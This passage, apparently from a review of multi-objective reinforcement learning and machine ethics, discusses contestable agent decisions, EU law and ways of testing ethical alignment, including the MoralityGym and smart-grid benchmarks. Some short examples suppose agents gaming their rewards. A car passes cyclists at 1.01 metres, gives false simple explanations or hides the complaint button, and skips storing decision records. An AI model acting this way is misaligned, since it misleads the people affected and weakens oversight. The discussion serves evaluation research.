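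- **A way to revise the policy.** New weights can take effect at once if the agent takes weights as an input. A new score or norm may require more training.

The person who objected should also be able to check the revision. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares ways to demonstrate an update. In its user study, participants give feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid, then review the updated policies. The choice of demonstration matters because a single drive past a cyclist could show that a self-driving car now keeps its distance, but not that it still brakes for pedestrians.

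Most of this is outside the scope of MORL, which usually treats the user as the person whose judgement counts. The aim of Deschamps's thesis, for instance, is to help ensure that agents make choices their users would endorse. But a passenger in a hurry might well endorse the close pass that frightened the cyclist.

### What European law provides

The law gives people some of these rights, but mostly for other kinds of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation uses purely automated processing of personal data to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. The organisation may do this only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and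 contest the decision.

This article might cover a taxi company whose software automatically bars a customer. It probably doesn't cover a car that passes a cyclist too closely, because the car isn't using her personal data to decide something about her.

In a 2025 ruling on an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An agent with an explicit utility function can easily provide this kind of answer, as the car does when it reports the weight at which it would have accelerated.

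Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with similarly serious effects on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't give people a right to have the decision changed. It also excludes safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity, so it probably wouldn't help a driver stuck at a learning traffic light or a household in a smart grid. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate rules for vehicles.

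The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties but depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear how far people can rely on it before those dates. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't depend on them.

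### Can trustworthiness be an objective?

Mannion and colleagues propose putting the requirements for trustworthy AI into the reward vector. They start from seven requirements from an expert group appointed by the European Commission: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, environmental and social well-being, and accountability. They argue that the problem is inherently multi-objective because these requirements can conflict with each other and with the agent's task. The vector for an electricity generator might contain fuel cost, emissions, noise and safety.

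This works well for emissions and noise, which depend on the agent's actions and which engineers can measure. It can also work for safety if, as Mannion and colleagues recommend, the utility function includes a threshold and doesn't rely on a weighted sum alone.

Transparency is harder to turn into a reward. Suppose the car gets a point whenever a passenger rates its explanation as clear. It could earn more points by choosing actions that are easy to justify, or by giving a simple explanation that is false. A penalty for each complaint would be worse, because if the car controls the complaint screen, it could reduce complaints by making the button hard to find.

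The agent also shouldn't be able to trade away a person's right to object for speed. Suppose that storing the record of a decision delays the car slightly, which loses the passenger 0.1 points of utility. The record earns 1 point for accountability, but a passenger in a hurry has given accountability a weight of 0.05, so the record adds only 0.05 points. The car therefore gains 0.05 points by not storing it, which benefits the passenger but leaves the cyclist without the evidence she needs to complain.

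The trade would be a mistake even if the person who gained were also the person who lost. People need to be able to object because the weights or scores may be wrong. If those weights also determine whether the car keeps a record, a mistake in the weights can prevent anyone from discovering that mistake.

Every right involves trade-offs. Nobody can hold a hearing while the car approaches a speed bump, and storing every video forever would be expensive and intrusive. Someone has to decide how long to keep records and how soon to answer complaints, but legislators or regulators can do this in advance, and the agent can then treat their decisions as fixed. Passengers can still switch off explanations meant only for them, because nobody else loses anything.

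### A complaint about a close pass

Suppose the car now has a component for fright, and its passenger has chosen weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for cost saving, 0.2 for comfort and 0.1 for fright. The car catches up with a cyclist.

| Option | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Fright | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass half a metre away | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | −2 | 1.54 |
| Slow down and leave room | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.47 |

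The car passes close to the cyclist, who notes its number and complains to the city's transport authority. In this example, the authority has the power to review such cases, and the company has to give it the record. The cyclist should get an account of the decision, but she doesn't need the passenger's name or destination.

She could object on several grounds, and each leads to a different remedy.

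| Objection | What the reviewer checks | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car was closer than it thought | Sensor data | Repair the sensors or the software that interprets them |
| The pass was more frightening than −2 suggests | Where the score came from | A new grounding, developed with cyclists |
| The passenger's hurry counted for too much | The weights | A minimum weight on fright |
| Nobody should trade a cyclist's safety for speed | The norms in force | A new norm |

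The sensor data shows that the car measured the distance correctly, so the reviewer considers the weights. With a minimum weight of 0.15 on fright and the other weights in the same proportions, this passenger's car would leave room, which scores 1.39 against 1.34 for passing close. But if a passenger put the remaining 0.85 on speed, the car would still pass close, with a score of 2.25 against 2.13. Preventing that requires a weight on fright above 0.2, or above 0.5 on a road where passing close gains 2 points of speed instead of 0.5. With a minimum that high, the car might make long detours to avoid streets with cyclists.

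The reviewer therefore chooses a norm that requires the car to leave at least 1.5 metres or stay behind. A shield can enforce this whatever the weights are, and the passenger can still choose how fast to drive elsewhere. If the car ranked its values instead of weighting them, the reviewer could also change their order.

Other people may object to the new norm. On a narrow road, the car may have to follow a cyclist for several minutes. The passenger or the drivers behind could ask for an exception when the cyclist stops and waves the car past. Their request should get the same kind of review as the cyclist's did.

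Before the company installs the norm, it can replay recorded encounters with cyclists and count the close passes the shield would have blocked and the new delays it would have caused. It should send the cyclist the result and the date of the change. The recordings can't show how cyclists react to a car that stays behind them, so the company also has to monitor the first drives under the new norm.

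## Testing whether an agent is ethically aligned

When the company replays its recordings, it counts the passes that the new norm forbids. The count doesn't depend on the car's rewards, so it can reveal bad driving even when the rewards are high. In many machine ethics experiments, researchers have no such independent measure. They train an agent on an ethical reward and then report how much of that reward it collected.

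### When the reward is also the measure

Suppose a designer penalises a self-driving car for passing within a metre of a cyclist, and the car learns to pass at 1.01 metres and 60 km/h. It gets a perfect ethical score because it collects no penalties, even though it terrifies cyclists. A high score shows that the agent learned what the designer specified, which is useful to know because agents often fail to do so. But because the score is calculated from the same reward the agent was trained on, it can't show whether that reward is right.

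A detector of violations helps if it is independent of the agent's reward. The detector in the Craftax experiments counted violations in each episode, and the labels in MACHIAVELLI record harms that the games' points don't measure. But a detector finds only what someone has defined as a violation. If it uses the same one-metre rule as the reward, it will not flag the fast pass. A detector that counts how often cyclists swerve or brake after a car overtakes them could find the mistake.

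Researchers can also measure what happens to the people or agents involved. Vishwanath and colleagues found that only one family of test problems was used much in the research they reviewed. In these problems, such as the ethical gathering game, several agents share resources, and researchers measure whether the community can support all its members. This is better than counting rewards, because an agent that starves still counts as a failure, however highly the designer scored each donation. However, it does not measure privacy or honesty.

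Another option is to work out which action a moral theory recommends and count how often the agent takes it. This test is only as reliable as the theory, and it is circular again if the designer also derived the reward from that theory. A simple count also doesn't measure how serious each disagreement is. An agent that agrees with the theory 95% of the time may be worse than one that agrees 90% of the time if only the first agent's disagreements lead to deaths.

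### Verdicts from people and the moral Turing test

People can object to something the designer never thought of, so their verdicts avoid the circularity. The company could show carefully chosen recordings of its car to cyclists, passengers and other drivers, and ask whether the driving was acceptable. The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues suggests that the judges should also see what else the car could have done. The company should report the cyclists' verdicts separately, since an average over everybody could hide them.

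Tests of whether an agent is ethically aligned are rare in this research. In *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, Chaput (2022) aims for systems that learn behaviour people judge to be ethical. He evaluated them in a simulator, using fictitious user profiles to show that the agents can learn preferences. Such profiles can show whether an agent follows them, but not whether anyone would approve of the resulting behaviour.

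In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than they would by guessing. This version favours machines that are good at talking, so the researchers also considered giving the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine did. But judges might then recognise the machine because it behaves better than the person. In a third version, the judge says which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person.

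In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argue that imitating people is the wrong basis for a moral test, because a machine could pass by deception, with poor reasoning, or while behaving worse than it is able to. For example, if a self-driving car's sensors detect a cyclist in the dark whom no human driver would have seen, hitting her is what a person would have done, but it is still a serious failure. They would instead have designers build transparent, accountable reasoning processes and verify that these reliably lead to the right behaviour.

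The objection is convincing for a car, because nobody needs the car to resemble a person. But although an engineer can verify that the car always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres, someone first has to decide that this is enough, and the cyclists' verdicts are good evidence about that. Verdicts are therefore more useful for choosing and correcting the standard, and verification is more useful for checking that the car meets it.

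### Why hypervolume says nothing about ethics

Hypervolume is among the most common standard measures in MORL. The researcher picks a reference point worse than any result of interest and measures the region between that point and the outcomes the agent can achieve, which is an area when there are two objectives. A larger hypervolume means that the agent has found better policies, a wider range of them, or both.

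The three driving policies from the section on norms show why this does not test ethics. Policy A scores 10 for the passenger's goal and −2 for ethics, B scores 9 and −0.5, and C, the only one that obeys the speed limit, scores 7 and 0.

| Policies the agent has learned | Hypervolume, reference point (0, −3) | Hypervolume, reference point (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 27 | 8 |
| A and B | 23.5 | 4.5 |
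| C | 21 | 7 |

With the first reference point, an agent that can only drive illegally ranks above one that always obeys the law. The second reference point reverses the order, because the illegal driver falls outside the region and the lawful one is just inside it. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of reference point, a technical decision that researchers don't usually make on ethical grounds.

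Hypervolume also treats every objective alike, so swapping the labels "speed" and "safety" wouldn't change the area. An illegal policy can also raise expected utility, the other common measure, by serving the passengers who care least about ethics. Both measures are useful for comparing algorithms that search for trade-offs, but neither can be used to decide which of those trade-offs an agent should be allowed to make.

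### A neighbourhood that shares electricity

Testing ethical behaviour also requires a suitable environment. In *Ethical Smart Grid*, Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas (2023) published the simulated electricity grid from Chaput's experiments with judging agents and dilemmas. The agents manage the buildings of a small neighbourhood with its own hydroelectric plant. The buildings have solar panels and batteries, and the neighbourhood can trade with the national grid, whose energy is more polluting.

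At every step, an agent chooses how much energy to consume from the local grid, store from it, consume from the battery, give to the neighbourhood, buy from the national grid and sell to it. Each choice is a number between 0 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by the largest amount that the agent's type of building can handle.

| Building | Largest amount per action | Battery capacity |
|---|---|---|
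| Household | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| Office | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh |
| School | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh |

The hourly needs of the buildings come from public data on energy use in Anchorage, Alaska, so they vary with the seasons.

The agent observes eleven continuous quantities. The three private ones are its battery level, its comfort at the previous step and the money it has made or spent. The other eight, which are the same for every agent, are the hour, the available energy and six measures of how the neighbourhood is doing, including wasted energy, the median comfort and the share of buildings whose comfort is below half the median.

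*Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* lists four moral rules for the simulator. An action is moral if it improves the building's own comfort, makes comfort more equal between buildings or avoids trade with the national grid, and immoral if it costs too much. Designers can reward the values behind these rules separately or together. The values often conflict, for example when a building can stay warm only by buying polluting energy. In some hours, though, there is plenty of energy for everyone, so the simulator also includes the easy cases that Chaput wants researchers to test and that most moral dilemmas leave out.

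The equality measure also has built-in moral assumptions. It compares buildings rather than people, so a cold school with hundreds of pupils counts no more than one cold household.

### What Chaput's experiments found

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* reports the first experiments in this simulator. They test QSOM, a version of Q-learning for continuous problems. QSOM learns 144 typical situations and nine typical actions, and keeps an ordinary table of estimates for them. It never reduces its learning rate, so it can keep adapting. The experiments compare QSOM with QDSOM, a close variant, and with two standard neural-network methods, DDPG and MADDPG.

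Each method ran ten times in neighbourhoods of 26 and about 100 buildings, with several reward functions. The equality and over-consumption rewards compare the neighbourhood's result with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that contributes little therefore isn't rewarded for its neighbours' efforts, as it would be if all agents shared one reward. The table gives average scores for the small neighbourhood with seasonal needs.

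| Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of comfort | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Avoiding over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Weighted sum: 0.8 over-consumption, 0.2 comfort | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Product of over-consumption and comfort | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| One change of reward during the run | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Two changes of reward during the run | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

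QSOM did best, or about as well as the best method, in nearly every comparison. This is good evidence that it learns these rewards better than the alternatives, at least with the settings the researchers found for each method. They chose all the settings using the problem in the last row, which may have favoured some methods.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about ethics, because each score is the same reward the agents learn from, averaged over the whole neighbourhood. The equality score, for example, is 1 minus the share of total comfort that would have to move between buildings to make their comfort equal. Three buildings with comforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.81, but three with comforts of 0.1 score 1. The researchers note that agents can satisfy the over-consumption reward by consuming nothing.

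They combined objectives to prevent such trivial solutions, but the weighted sum only partly succeeds. QSOM's score of 0.89 could mean no over-consumption and a comfort of 0.45, or some over-consumption (a score of 0.87) and a comfort of 0.97. The product is more informative because, if neither part can exceed 1, an average product of 0.81 means that both parts averaged at least 0.81.

The last two rows show tests of whether agents can adapt when society's values change. In the test with two changes, the reward covers only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps, then adds equality, and adds comfort after step 6,000. But equality is an easy objective, so adding it can raise the score even if the agents learn nothing. An agent that scores 0.87 on over-consumption and already treats everyone equally would get 0.935 as soon as the reward changed. A better test of adaptation would be to score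 the agents on the new reward just before each change and again some time after it.

Researchers could make the test less circular by training agents on one set of measures and grading them on another. The simulator already has some of what they would need. In the experiment with judging agents, for example, an agent could earn credit for giving away a single watt. Researchers could check whether such gifts had helped anyone by looking at the share of buildings with very low comfort.

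Chaput's later experiments, with agents that ask users about dilemmas, measured how many questions users would have to answer. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* reports that grouping similar dilemmas automatically would have required 1,826 questions in 10,000 steps, compared with 42 when a researcher drew the boundaries by hand. The experiments also checked that the agent tries each action about equally often in a given situation, so that its estimates are comparable. Always picking the least-tried action reduced the standard deviation of the number of tries from 2.4 to 0.4 on average.

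To keep the list of options short, the agent treats two actions as the same if all six amounts differ by less than 3%, but this test can miss an ethical problem. For a school, 3% is 6,150 Wh, more than twice the most that a household can consume in one step, so the school's user would never see a choice that could matter a great deal to the neighbours.

Deschamps returned to this kind of test in his 2026 thesis. According to its LIRIS summary, the thesis examines the difficulties of evaluating ethical alignment and illustrates them with a case study on a smart-grid simulator.

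### Trolley problems as a benchmark

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark from trolley problems. Its 98 environments are variants of 11 layouts, with different numbers of humans, animals and robots on the tracks. The agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push bystanders. It earns 100 points for reaching its destination and loses 100 if a trolley hits it, but these points don't depend on what happens to anyone else.

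A separate part of the program evaluates the agent's morality. The designer writes a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's policy respects it, and the morality score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference the designer considers significant. If β is 0.01 and there are two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs any change the agent could make on the lower one.

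In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it, which kills three, or pushes a bystander in front of it, which kills one. The table shows how the three options score under each possible order of two norms.

| Action | Deaths | "Don't push anyone" first | "Minimise deaths" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
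| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The same behaviour can therefore be rated almost perfect or almost worthless, depending on the chain. This is a strength of the benchmark, because designers have to state their ethical standard. But the scores are hard to interpret. Under the first chain, two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002, so researchers also need to check the scores for individual norms.

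Rosen and colleagues tested five agents. One acts at random. Another, trained with the common algorithm PPO, learns only from the points for the task. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO try to keep the moral cost of violations below a limit, and "shaped PPO" subtracts that cost from its reward. The researchers used four chains:

- The utility chain minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots.
- The dual-process chain is similar, but for each group it ranks not pushing anyone into harm above minimising the number harmed.
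- Two further chains add a norm against harm to the agent itself, just above the norm on minimising harm to robots.

| Chain and dilemma | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, simple switch | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Utility, complex switches (Switch7) | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Dual-process, push or switch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
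| Dual-process with agent harm, push, switch or self-sacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

Shaped PPO scored highest in all 14 reported combinations of chain and layout. The researchers conclude that existing methods for safe learning often fail at moral dilemmas.

The result for ordinary PPO is the most informative because its training included nothing about morality. The PPO agent did worse than random behaviour in 12 of the 14 combinations. It protected itself well, which it was rewarded for, but protected humans poorly, since it had no reward for doing so. Learning to do a task well can therefore make an agent more dangerous than one that acts at random.

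Shaped PPO's success is less surprising, because it learned to avoid a cost derived from the same chain used to grade it. *MoralityGym* separates the task from the moral evaluation, but training an agent on the moral cost makes the evaluation circular again. Researchers could reduce this circularity by testing agents on unseen layouts, which would at least show whether the agents had learned a norm or just the solution to one puzzle. The benchmark's design makes such tests easy to set up.

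The constrained methods may also have done poorly because their limit on moral cost was zero. In many of these dilemmas somebody gets hurt whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet that limit. PPO-Lagrangian scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14 combinations, but this may be weak evidence about whether the method could keep a car from speeding, where full compliance is possible.

The random agent's 0.955 in the last row is also suspect. The highest norm there is not to push a human into harm, and an agent that moves at random probably seldom manages to push anyone. An incompetent agent can therefore score well on a norm that only forbids something. *MoralityGym* also reports the points for the task, and a reader needs both figures to tell a considerate agent from an incompetent one.

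### From a simulated dilemma to a street

Simulated dilemmas are useful for exposing failures. If an agent pushes a bystander in a grid world where it has access to everyone's exact position, researchers should not expect it to behave better in a crowded street. Simulations also let researchers repeat an emergency thousands of times without hurting anyone, and change one detail at a time to see what affects the agent's behavior.

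Success in *MoralityGym* is much harder to generalize to real driving. The program tells the agent how many people are at each position and whether each character is a human, an animal or a robot, and the trolleys follow fixed paths. A self-driving car has to infer such facts from its sensors, and pedestrians may change direction. Rosen and colleagues argue that trolley problems isolate moral distinctions that also matter in driving and medicine. This is reasonable for the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, but a car will face that choice far less often than routine decisions such as how to overtake a cyclist.

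Any test can miss rare failures. *MoralityGym* evaluates a policy over 100 episodes by default. An agent that breaks a norm once in every thousand episodes would get a perfect score in about 90% of evaluations, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Even a perfect score rules out only violation rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The company would need about three million drives without an injury to show, with the same confidence, that a car injures someone on fewer than one drive in a million, and those drives would have to be similar to the ones it wants to make claims about.

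A simulator can run three million drives overnight, but those drives test the car only against the simulator's model of a street. Simulation is therefore best used to reject bad agents early. The company can then release the remaining agents gradually, starting on easy roads, and keep counting close passes and complaints.

### Properties that no benchmark measures

No benchmark seems to test whether an agent serves its user and obeys norms at the same time. *MoralityGym* has norms but no user with preferences of their own, while the usual MORL benchmarks have preferences but no norms. Combining them would be fairly easy. Researchers could let simulated passengers in a self-driving car choose every possible set of preference weights, then report the highest number of norm violations and how well the car followed each passenger's wishes. The first measure would show whether the norms hold whatever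 the user prefers, and the second would reveal a car that obeys the law by ignoring its passenger.

Value sensitivity is harder to test, because a benchmark usually comes with a list of the values at stake. A test would have to include a value that appears in no reward and no norm. For example, someone in one smart grid household could depend on a ventilator, and the data could show this medical need. Researchers could then check whether any agent flags the risk before cutting that household's power. The test would work only once, because after publication designers could add a reward for protecting ventilators, and a high score would no longer show that the agent had noticed the value on its own.

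The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues is a usable model for testing transparency, but nobody seems to have turned it into a shared benchmark for learning agents.

Researchers could partly test contestability in a simulator by submitting an objection, having a reviewer order a change, and measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes as ordered without getting worse elsewhere. But a simulator can't show whether a company reads its complaints or gives its reviewers any authority. Checking that would take something closer to an audit, in which outsiders file real complaints and record how the company handles them.
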